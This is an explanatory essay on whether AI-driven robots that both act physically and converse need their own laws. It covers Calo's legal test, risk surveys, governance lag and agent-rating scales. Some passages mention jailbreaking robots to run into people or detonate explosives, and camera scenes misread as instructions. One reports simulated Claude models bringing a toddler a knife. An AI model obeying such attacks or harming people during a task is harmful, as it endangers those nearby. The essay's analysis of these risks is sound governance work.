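# Do AI systems that act in both the physical and the social world need distinct governance?

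## Machines that act and converse, and what would make governing them a distinct problem

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a factory robot or a self-driving car. Engineers have recently begun to run robots with the same kind of large model that powers chatbots, so these robots can carry a tray and also hold a conversation, look something up, send a message or place an order. They act in the physical domain when they move, touch or change material things, and in the social domain when they inform, persuade, accompany or transact with people and institutions.

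Governments already regulate machinery and cars, and some now regulate chatbots. People disagree about whether a machine that does the work of all three needs its own laws and institutions. Much of the disagreement is about two practical matters, supervision and withdrawal. Supervision means watching what a system does and being able to correct it before harm occurs. Withdrawal means taking it out of use by stopping one machine, suspending a fleet, recalling a product or retiring a service.

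*Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of its subject. It uses "physical AI" for systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, and distinguishes this from embodied AI. That distinction matters little for governance.

### From the caged arm to the general-purpose robot

| Machine | What it senses | What it decides | What it can affect |
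|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a cage | Its own joints, perhaps a part on a belt | Very little; it repeats a programmed path | The workpiece, and anyone who gets inside the fence |
| Robotaxi | Road, traffic, pedestrians | Route, speed, when to brake or yield | Passengers and other road users |
| Chat assistant with tools | Text, images and files from users and websites | What to reply, which tool to call | Beliefs, accounts, bookings, files |
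| General-purpose robot | Rooms, objects, speech, and any data it can reach online | How to carry out an open-ended request, including what to touch and what to say | Nearby objects and bodies, the people it talks with, the accounts it can use |

The caged arm does one bounded task in one known setting. Its safety comes mostly from the fence, which keeps people out of reach whatever the program gets wrong. A robotaxi also has only one job, driving, but it has no fence. Its engineers instead specify an operational design domain, the conditions (places, speeds, weather) in which they designed it to work. A chat assistant can discuss almost any subject but cannot touch anything. Its permissions, meaning the accounts and tools its operator lets it use, limit what it can do. It can do physical harm only through a person or another machine that acts on its output.

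None of these limits fully carries over to a general-purpose robot. A fence would defeat the robot's purpose, since it has to work beside people. Its maker cannot easily list in advance the rooms it will enter and the requests it will receive. Permissions can still limit what it does with its accounts, but not what it might accidentally knock over. Operational reach is the range of tasks, places and relationships in which a system can act. A robotaxi performs one task in many places, while a chat assistant covers many tasks and relationships but has no body. A general-purpose robot would have a broad range of all three, if it works as its makers hope.

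### How an instruction becomes a movement

Most such robots run on a vision-language-action model, software that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions, such as "put the cup on the tray", into robot movements.

1. The robot's cameras take a picture. Software converts both the picture and the words into lists of numbers, in a common form, so that the model can relate the word "cup" to one patch of the image.
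2. From those numbers the model computes a short run of targets: where each joint should be over the next fraction of a second, and how far the fingers should open. Earlier training, on images and text and on recordings of robots at work, shaped that computation.
3. Motor controllers, a much older technology, drive the joints to those targets.
4. The cameras take a new picture and the cycle repeats until the task is done. If the cup slips, the next picture shows a cup on the floor, and the next movement starts from there.

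Because no programmer writes a rule about cups anywhere in this loop, the robot can handle a cup it has never encountered, but nobody can tell by reading the code what it will do with one.

Longer jobs usually need a second model to plan. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a "high-level brain" that talks with people, plans the steps, calls tools such as Google Search, and then hands the movement to a vision-language-action model. The planner also detects from camera images when a step is finished, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Google put its accuracy at this at 91.3%. Because the same program converses and directs the robot's actions, what a person says to the robot and what the robot finds online can both change how it moves.

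The same model can also run very different machines. A cup looks much the same through the cameras of two robots with different joints, and much of what a task requires does not depend on how the robot is built. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a humanoid called Apollo and a pair of Franka arms could do tasks that trainers had shown only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, and that the reverse was also true. A later version runs on the robot without a network connection, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* says it adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples.

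General language models, though not made for robots, can control them by writing code, and they have become surprisingly good at it. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the evaluation company Playground, reports that in November 2026 such models held the top two places in Playground's robot-control index, ahead of every system with a dedicated robot architecture. The same model may therefore both answer questions in a browser and control a robot.

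### How far deployment has come

Most robots at work in late 2026 do not both act and converse. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, with the largest share in China. Most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Self-driving taxis carry passengers in some big cities. About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is about 82,000. That would be a thirtyfold rise in two years, but still less than 2% of the number of industrial robots already installed. Shipment figures also don't show how many of these machines do useful work. Rachman and colleagues expect much of the near-term growth to come from robots that look less human.

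The best-known factory trial involves Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers, with one model handling the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands, and succeeded 96% of the time. This was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how long the robot runs between mistakes. The robot's body is also unusually general, but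 the task was close to one for a specialized tool.

Results were more uneven in a broader test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

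Google's own figures for an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, are similarly uneven across tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists a 92% success rate for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in.

Progress has sped up, though. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then reached 43% three months later. The company adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Forecasts of household robots also deserve some suspicion. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of them, including a South Korean minister's prediction in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Jie Tan, a director of robotics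 at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years, but says that three years ago the answer would have been "Probably not in my lifetime."

### A robot in a care home

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch coffee and clean sheets so that the human staff have time to sit and talk. In a variation on their example, the robot also does some of the talking. One firm builds its body, and another supplies the model that runs it and changes that model through over-the-air updates, which are software changes sent over a network to machines already in use. The care home is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The robot lifts and carries objects, talks with residents, messages their families and orders supplies.

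This robot is hypothetical and, judging by the dishwasher results, would be too unreliable to keep in use. But the business arrangement behind it is real. Google makes robot software and leaves the bodies to companies such as Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

A care home resident asks a robot for water to take with her pills and mentions that she felt dizzy in the night. The robot brings the water, messages her daughter about the dizziness, and adds pill boxes to the weekly order. If any of this goes wrong, the firm that built the robot's arm, the firm that trained its model and the home that wrote its instructions each controlled only part of what the robot did.

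### Three things "distinctive" can mean

People who call such a robot a distinctive problem may mean quite different things by it, and they then argue past each other.

They may mean that it poses a kind of problem that no earlier machine, person or institution has posed. This claim is the hardest to establish, because lawyers are good at finding precedents. Suppose that after an update the robot starts clearing walking frames out of the corridor, which nobody programmed or ordered it to do, and a resident falls. Lawyers could find a precedent in the long-standing rules about dogs, which are also possessions that do things their owners neither chose nor foresaw.

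Or they may mean a familiar problem made worse. The maker of a patient hoist recalls it if it has a weak bolt. A fault in a shared model can arrive overnight in several makers' machines, in hundreds of homes. A recall is still the right idea, but it has to work faster and across more companies.

The remaining possibility is that some problems arise only when a machine can both act physically and converse. A resident says bitterly that she might as well take the whole bottle of pills, and asks the robot to bring it. A chat assistant could answer her badly but could not fetch the pills, and a carrying machine without speech would never have received the request. A problem belongs in this category if removing either the machine's body or its ability to converse would eliminate it.

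Some experimental evidence supports taking this possibility seriously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In the written hypotheticals, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real kitchen. Still, a model that passes its written tests and a body that passes its machinery tests could together make an unsafe robot.

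The remedy depends on the problem. A new kind of problem needs new rules. A familiar one that has grown may need only more inspectors and quicker recalls. If the problem comes from combining physical and social action, the rules may all exist already, with no one responsible for assessing the whole machine.

### Calo's test of legal exceptionalism

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that robots would prove "exceptional" because of their bodies, their unpredictable behaviour and their social presence. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, restated as a definition Calo's standard for when a technology needs a separate field of law. Under this definition, a new technology warrants moderate legal exceptionalism if its widespread adoption would require systemic changes in the law or legal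 institutions to preserve or displace an existing balance of values.

The word "moderate" describes a position between people who want special laws for every new technology and people who think general laws can cover them all. Danaher gives the example of online harassment. Nova Scotia passed a special law against it, while critics of such laws thought the existing rules on harassment were general enough.

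"Mainstreaming" means that the technology has come into wide use, though Danaher admits that it is hard to say how wide that use must be. General-purpose robots are not yet in wide use, according to the figures above. But lawmakers can apply the test before they are, because it concerns what widespread use would require.

Injury claims show most easily how keeping an old value can require changing a rule. The law holds that people whom others wrongfully hurt deserve compensation, but it usually requires them to show that the injury was reasonably foreseeable. If no one could have foreseen what the care-home robot did with the walking frames, the injured resident gets nothing under the existing rule. To keep compensating such people, the law has to change the rule, perhaps by moving to strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove fault. That change alone would hardly be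 systemic, but Calo, in Danaher's summary, expected several changes together, including a new criminal offence of putting harmful technologies into play and perhaps a single US authority for robots, which now fall to different agencies depending on their use. Danaher broadly agreed, adding that Calo's examples mostly concern gaps in liability and that other gaps could open too, for instance when nobody can be held to account for a machine's decision.

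A technology can pass this test without posing a new kind of problem. Calo thought the internet's cheap communication over any distance differed from mail and telephone mostly in degree. Courts still had to revisit basic questions of jurisdiction, such as whether a Pennsylvania court could hear a suit against a Californian company because Pennsylvanians could use its website. Machines that act and converse would therefore pass if they made a familiar problem bad enough, or if the combination of those abilities caused the problem.

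The definition's weak point is that it sets no threshold for what counts as "systemic". Almost any legal change preserves or displaces some balance of values, so the definition depends mostly on that word. For the care-home robot, the practical issue is whether courts and regulators could deal with the fall, the faulty update and the bottle of pills by stretching existing rules.

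## The argument that body, unpredictability and social presence together create a new problem

Calo had a particular reason for doubting that judges could stretch the old rules to cover robots. Calo thought that a transformative technology has a few essential qualities, which determine the legal assumptions it upsets. For robots he named embodiment, emergence and social valence. Robots have bodies that can injure, they do useful things that nobody fully predicted, and people respond to them somewhat as they respond to each other. (Jack Balkin, another law professor, replied that what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, not on an essence.)

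The argument does not depend on very clever machines. Calo deliberately left out conscious robots and expected robotics to advance mostly by solving known technical problems and getting cheaper.

### Embodiment: software that can injure

For decades American courts and lawmakers were lenient toward software. If a word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript, the writer would hardly think of suing Microsoft. Under the economic loss doctrine, judges often refuse damages for purely financial losses, and they have applied it to lost data. Congress also protected online platforms from liability for what their users say, through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. If one Facebook user defrauds another through the site, the victim cannot hold Facebook responsible. Calo thought this leniency had promoted innovation and was possible because only information was at stake.

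Robots also run on software, but the economic loss doctrine does not bar claims for physical injury, and courts have already let people sue when a software fault injured them. Congress would also struggle to justify a version of Section 230 for robots, since much of the case for the original was about protecting speech, not physical acts. Yet Calo believed that robotics needs independent developers as much as personal computing did, and the fear of lawsuits could keep them away. Lawmakers would have to reconsider the balance between innovation and compensation that they had already settled for software.

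Calo accepted that machines have always injured people and that some of the oldest injury cases concern physical objects, but he thought a physical danger that depends on code was new. Two physically identical robots can behave very differently because of a small difference in their software, which may come from a corporate laboratory or a teenager's bedroom. People cannot tell which software a robot has by looking at it.

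It is also unclear whether such code counts as a product. American product liability is often strict, but it generally covers only tangible things. Someone who ate a poisonous mushroom because an encyclopedia listed it as safe could not rely on strict liability, since the fault lay in the information. Calo extended this point by drawing on Nora Engstrom, a legal scholar who studied 3D printers. If a toothbrush printed at home cuts the user's gums, the designer supplied only a file, and nobody sold a toothbrush. In the care home, if a faulty update rather than a weak joint caused the resident's fall, the firm that wrote the update could argue that it too supplied only information. Calo left open whether courts would accept this. He also acknowledged that 3D printing and synthetic biology turn code into physical effects, so embodiment in his sense is not unique to robots.

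### Emergence: useful surprises

Calo uses "emergence" to mean unpredictably useful behaviour. He avoided "autonomy" because it suggests that the machine has intentions. Engineers want emergence because it lets them set a goal and train a system to reach it instead of coding every movement. Making a robot fully predictable would mean going back to something like the programmed path of the caged arm.

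The foreseeability requirement in injury law is the most obviously affected, as with the walking frames. Calo identified a less obvious problem with the principle of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case of 1863, a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The victim did not have to prove who had been careless, because barrels do not normally fall from well-run warehouses. The principle shifts the burden of explanation to the defendant, who usually knows more about what happened. But the victim has to show that the defendant had "exclusive control" over what caused the injury.

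Calo asked readers to imagine several robotic systems that together diagnose and treat a hospital patient. The principle helps people like this patient, who was unconscious and cannot say what went wrong. But the manufacturer and several programmers may each have controlled part of what happened, and perhaps nobody had exclusive control. A judge then has to drop the requirement of exclusive control or reject the patient's claim.

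Software can cause this kind of surprise without a body, as several of Calo's examples show. The comedian Stephen Colbert's television show ran a Twitter account that automatically inserted the names of Fox News presenters into film reviews. One of its posts implied that a presenter had taken communion while drunk, though no person had written that. A policy brief from the think tank interface describes the same difficulty with AI agents. It is hard to say who, if anyone, should answer for a harm that neither the developer nor the user intended or reasonably foresaw.

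Giving a system a body increases the pressure to find someone responsible for the harm it causes. Judges are quicker to assign responsibility for physical harm than for lost data, and more reluctant to leave an innocent victim uncompensated. Emergence makes fault harder to show in the usual ways. Calo therefore thought that systems with both a body and emergent behavior pose the most acute challenges. More recently, AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* makes much the same complaint about home robots, that product liability assumes predictable products and clear human oversight.

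### Social valence: between object and person

People readily treat moving things as social beings. In a 1944 experiment, participants attributed social roles to simple shapes moving on a screen. The psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues later found that people did not consider robots alive but still tended to attribute mental states to them. People also found it hard to cause robots discomfort. Kahn's group suggested that robots may belong in a new category, neither object nor living agent.

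Calo cites a bomb-disposal soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a disabled robot. In American law, someone hurt while rescuing another person can often claim compensation, but not if they were rescuing a possession, even a pet. The rule seems to assume that risking one's life for a thing is eccentric. That assumption fails if most people would form such attachments to a certain kind of robot and the manufacturer designed it with that in mind.

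A robot's appearance can also affect who gets blamed. In a Stanford study, people who worked through a robot gave it more of the blame for failures and more of the praise for successes when it looked more human. Calo speculated that makers of surgical robots might therefore try to control how hospitals introduce the machines, perhaps by forbidding names and genders, so that patients are less likely to sue the manufacturer.

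According to a footnote in Calo's article, researchers at Carnegie Mellon had to redesign a nursing robot called Pearl to look more human so that patients would follow its advice to exercise and take their pills. That is useful when the advice is good, but a care home resident would presumably be just as ready to follow it if the robot had confused two pill bottles.

The evidence for social valence is suggestive but uneven. The story of the soldier is an anecdote, and Calo notes that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers the general effect overrated. Most of these studies also predate robots that converse fluently. Conversation probably strengthens the effect, but Calo's sources do not measure by how much.

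### Do the three reinforce one another?

Calo called the qualities "distinct but mutually reinforcing", and his example was social valence. A robot's body and its apparently spontaneous actions together lead people to treat it as a social being. Suppose the care-home robot begins bringing a resident her cardigan on cold mornings, though nobody programmed it to. She may well take this for kindness. She would be less likely to do so if the cardigan arrived on a timer, or if a chatbot suggested she put one on.

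Calo's police example combines body, unpredictability and social presence. When an officer hits someone with a patrol car, other officers still drive the same model the next day. If a humanoid police robot were involved in a fatal accident, Calo expected the public might not see that model on patrol for some time. The robot's body makes the death possible. People react to the robot as they might to a culprit rather than a faulty car, because its behaviour looks like a decision and its shape looks human.

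Social valence can in turn increase physical danger, as the soldier's dash shows. Calo gives less evidence that it increases unpredictability. People who trust a robot may give it vaguer and more ambitious requests, which would leave more room for surprises. This is plausible, but his examples don't establish it.

Calo thought courts might eventually need a legal category halfway between person and object, which would be the kind of systemic change his test requires. But he allowed that judges might instead decide case by case, treating a robot as more like a person for some purposes, such as calculating damages, but not for others, such as the law of the sea.

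### From qualities to a list of harms

Perlo, Robey and colleagues, including Fazl Barez, Luciano Floridi and Jakob Mökander, gave the argument a modern form in *Embodied AI* (2025). They began with harms rather than essential qualities and sorted the harms into four categories.

Physical risks include both attacks and accidents. Large language models are vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and so are robots that run on these models. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could jailbreak a robot to make it detonate explosives or run into people. An attacker might also exploit a vision-language-action model by arranging a scene in front of the camera that the model misreads as an instruction. A humanoid might cause an accident by putting a full glass of milk on a tilted table, or by behaving badly in a real room after training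 only in simulated ones.

The informational risks are loss of privacy and misinformation. A robot can follow people through the house and record more than a camera fixed in one room. It can also repeat its developer's propaganda to them. The economic risks are lost jobs, wider inequality (rich people could buy fleets of robots while poorer people have to rent) and the concentration of power among fleet owners. The social risks include bias, unclear accountability, opaque decisions, unhealthy attachment and large changes in how people live, such as the loss of skills as they hand tasks over to machines.

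Perlo and colleagues then examined policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and rated how well the rules for three related technologies cover each risk. The possible grades were high coverage, partial coverage that probably needs significant adjustment, and a significant lack of rules.

| Risk | Classic robots | Autonomous vehicles | Virtual agents |
|---|---|---|---|
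| Deliberate harm | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Accidental harm | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Privacy violations | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Misinformation | Partial or high | Significant lack | Partial or high |
| Lost jobs | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |
| Inequality | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |
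| Concentration of power | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |
| Bias and discrimination | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Accountability and liability | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Trust and transparency | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Attachment to machines | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |
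| Transformation of society | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |

Sixteen of the 36 ratings are at the lowest grade. Perlo and colleagues drew the risk categories from published research and conversations with experts, and their discussion of laws supports the ratings in general terms. But they give no scoring rule, so another team could not work out how much law it takes to move a risk from "lack" to "partial". Each rating also summarises three jurisdictions with quite different rules. The conference version, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, appeared in a track for position papers, and the ratings are best taken as informed judgement in support of a position.

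The evidence for the risks also varies. Perlo and colleagues cite experimental research on the danger of jailbroken robots, but they cite *Her*, a 2013 film, for the claim that people will fall in love with robots and be distraught when someone resets the machine's memory.

A larger problem is that the table has no column for embodied AI. It rates rules for robots, cars and software agents separately, so it cannot directly show that combining them creates a gap. Fifteen of the 16 lowest ratings fall in rows where all three technologies get the same mark. Rules about lost jobs, for example, are missing for both factory arms and chatbots, so we would expect them to be missing for a machine that resembles both. In *Most AI governance doesn't govern* (2026), Covi Franklin found similar gaps for AI in general. Franklin scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risks, on a scale from 0 (the risk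 is not addressed) to 3 (there are provisions and a way to enforce them). The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed.

The exception in the table is misinformation from autonomous vehicles. Rules for cars do little about false statements, presumably because cars have rarely communicated with people, but rules for virtual agents address the problem at least partly. Applying those rules to cars that converse might solve it, provided that someone recognizes the need.

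Perlo and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They concede that many of their risks are extensions of those from purely virtual AI, and that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term. They reply that physical presence makes the risks more immediate and pervasive, so safer language models alone would not be enough, and they recommend certification and clearer liability rules. This is a fair reason to act, though they are mostly describing familiar problems getting worse.

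*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the launch post of a new safety project, lists similar risks, from accidents to emotional dependency and inequality. It estimates that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build robot models, while dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". Those figures would help explain why the risks are neglected, but they do not show whether the risks form one problem.

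### Liu's argument about speed

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026), who directs embodied-AI work at a research institute in Shenzhen, is less concerned with the harms themselves than with whether governments will notice them in time. Liu defines governance lag as the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with it. Liu argues that this lag comes earlier in the causal chain than lost jobs, because a government that sees a problem late will also be late to limit it, but does not claim that the lag will always do more harm.

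One of the three differences Liu describes from earlier automation is that robot makers can reuse the same model. Engineers used to build automation around a particular production line, so an improvement stayed there, whereas an improvement to a shared model could reach warehouses, farms and hospitals. Liu admits that this is mostly a possibility for now, because such systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and buyers have to pay for machines, get them certified and redesign their workplaces. It is therefore likely that robots will arrive slowly and that software updates will then change what the installed ones can do much faster than regulators for each sector can adjust.

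Another difference is that tasks change before jobs disappear. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over transport inside a warehouse while people continue to pick, pack and check goods. Employment statistics barely change because the workers keep their jobs, but their hours, pace of work and bargaining power may change. Labour ministries are better prepared for sudden factory closures than for gradual changes like these.

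Finally, a company that supplies a model or cloud platform may determine what thousands of robots can do and how hard it is to switch to a rival supplier, but injuries and lost hours occur at the sites where other companies use the robots. A regulator who visits a site can see these effects, but a company in another country may have made the decisions that caused them.

These differences lead to three lags, and Liu proposes a measure for each.

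- Observational lag is the time before deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible. Useful indicators are how often companies report, how old the data are, and what share of deployments the reports cover.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty, a formal regulatory review or a funded programme. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.
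- Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Suppose that robots begin to take over night rounds in a country's care homes in January 2030. Reliable figures appear in March 2031, an observational lag of 14 months, and a regulator opens a formal review that September, an institutional lag of six months. If night staff began losing hours in June 2030 and retraining money reaches them in June 2032, the distributive lag is 24 months. These periods overlap, so they should not be added together. If only large chains report, the regulator may respond quickly to problems in their homes and miss the rest.

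Observational lag is hard to measure because officials, by definition, did not see when it began. Someone has to reconstruct the starting point later, probably from company records, which is one reason Liu wants large deployers to report regularly. Current statistics would not be enough. The worldwide figure for 2024, 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, does not show which robots use general models or what work they took over.

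Liu acknowledges that direct data on general-model robots are thin and that the figures come mainly from conventional industrial robots. The historical examples, Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, show economic shocks hitting weak institutions, and Liu calls them illustrative rather than predictive. The article also presents governance lag as a form of the "pacing problem", the long-recognised tendency of technology to change faster than law.

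Liu's three differences are shared models, shifting tasks and powerful upstream suppliers. None of them requires a robot that talks, and office software has all three. A robot's physical form partly weakens the argument, because machines spread more slowly than apps and so give governments some time to prepare. Liu's argument strongly supports treating embodied AI as a familiar problem made worse, but it gives weaker support to the idea that combining physical and social action creates a new one.

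### Addition or interaction

The case for a distinct problem is stronger if a machine's risks interact, so that the combination causes harm that separate machines would not. Several risks in one machine are not enough by themselves. A car can crash, pollute the air, record its driver's movements and leave its buyer in debt, but different agencies deal with these risks and can mostly do so separately.

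Whether the combination adds risk can in principle be measured. Suppose a care home's silent carrying robots injure four people a year and its chat assistants injure two through bad advice. If robots that did both jobs injured ten, rather than the six expected from adding the two risks, the combination would account for the other four. Calo, Liu, and Perlo and colleagues offer no such comparison. The written and simulated tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues come closer, but many of the failures came from misunderstanding the surroundings, which could happen with a silent robot too.

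Without measurements, one can still ask what would happen if the two abilities were in separate machines.

| Problem | Robot that cannot converse | Chat assistant without a body | What the combination adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker talks the system into hurting someone | The attacker needs another way in | It can produce harmful text but cannot strike anyone | A route from words to physical force |
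| A resident takes the wrong pills on its advice | It gives no advice | It advises but cannot fetch the pills | Advice and pills from the same trusted source |
| The system misjudges an object and injures someone | This can still happen | No direct injury | Little |
| Nobody foresaw the harm | This can still happen | This can still happen, usually without injury | Little |
| People become attached | Soldiers did | Chatbot users do | Probably a stronger bond |
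| The system records private life | It sees rooms | It keeps conversations | A fuller record, and the chance to ask about what it sees |
| People lose work | Physical tasks go | Desk tasks go | Jobs that need both become replaceable |

Jailbreaking is the clearest example of a robot's physical and social abilities interacting. An attacker uses prompts to make the robot cause physical harm, which is possible only because it both responds to language and controls motors. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of such vulnerabilities, argues more generally that tightly coupling AI decisions to physical execution creates risks beyond those of either alone. A machinery inspector and a chatbot tester, each checking one part, could both miss harmful movements that a prompt can trigger.

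Most of the jobs at risk from a carrying robot or a chatbot would be at risk from one of them alone, so the total effect on these jobs is the sum of the machines' separate effects. A care assistant's job is different because it involves both lifting people and talking with them. Neither machine could do the whole job, but one that combined their abilities might.

Calo's most persuasive pairing, injury with unpredictability, doesn't depend on conversation. A robotaxi can injure someone in a way that nobody foresaw, and the victim will have the same trouble proving fault. Social valence doesn't depend on conversation either, since the robot that the soldier ran to save couldn't converse. These interactions are real and may justify changes to liability law. But they support special treatment for unpredictable machines with bodies, including quite narrow ones, rather than for machines that act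 in both the physical and the social world.

Even where the interaction is real, not everything called a robot will have it. A delivery cart and a talking care assistant have little in common beyond sensors and motors. Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots* compares a single robot policy to a single "vehicle policy" for forklifts, bicycles, cars and 18-wheel trucks. Regulating particular combinations of abilities would make more sense, but this is difficult too. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that no straightforward rule limits risky combinations of robotic and AI capabilities without hindering innovation. The care home, for example, would be buying the robot because it can both talk and carry, so restricting that combination could remove the reason to buy it.

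## The argument that breadth of reach matters more than having a body

Some researchers think a system becomes harder to govern as it learns to do more kinds of task and gains more ways to affect the world, whether or not it has a body. A system can act through motors, but also through the accounts it can use and the people who do what it asks, so a chat assistant with enough permissions might be as hard to govern as a robot.

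Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, list a body as one of several additions that can make a finished model more capable. Others include more computing time for each answer, tools, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. For example, Google DeepMind combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger to make Big Sleep, which has no body but was the first language-model agent to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it. Goemans and colleagues argue that testing a model before release is not enough, because its developer cannot foresee everything that other people will attach to it. These attachments include sensors and motors, which they expect to matter more in future.

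### Four dimensions of an AI agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a way to make this view precise. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and settled on four properties that vary by degree:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
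- Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue. Switching off a light is a simple goal, and choosing the right interest rate for a country is a complex one.
- Generality is the range of roles and tasks in which the agent works well.

Each property has levels from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. In the table, the "principal" is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

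| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games |
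| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Handles most kinds of human cognitive task |
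| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones | Handles all human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy depends on how much the agent can change in its environment and how consequential that environment is. In a simulated environment, the agent works within fixed boundaries, and people can often undo its changes. In a mediated environment, it affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it acts on material things directly, and the changes last. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, rates only E.1 because it can change nothing except a game.

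| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it only observes | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| A little | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| A substantial amount | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Almost everything | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Below the top row of the matrix, each step down or to the right adds one level. Having a body therefore adds one level over acting through people, and an agent can gain the same amount by becoming more influential in the environment where it already acts. A robot that can change only a little ranks the same as a program that has substantial influence through people. The matrix thus expresses in numbers the idea that a body is one means among several. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the numbers as a rough guide and say that the weights may need adjusting, so the matrix is not evidence for that idea.

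The three environments also leave out some actions. An agent can delete a company's live database without needing a person to carry out the deletion or touching a material object. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cover such cases by distinguishing software replicas, live digital services, shared social processes, simulated worlds and physical systems. They group social and physical settings together as places where effects are hard to reverse. They also warn against ranking every system on a single scale of autonomy, since a weak model can hold broad credentials while a strong one has no authority to act.

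### Rating four machines

The table below uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings for Waymo's self-driving taxi. The other ratings are the author's own. The care-home robot is rated on the assumption that it works as intended.

| Machine | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Whose rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a cage | A.1 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 | Author's own |
| Robotaxi | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
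| Chat assistant with tools | A.4 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.4 | Author's own |
| Care-home robot | A.3 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.4 | Author's own |

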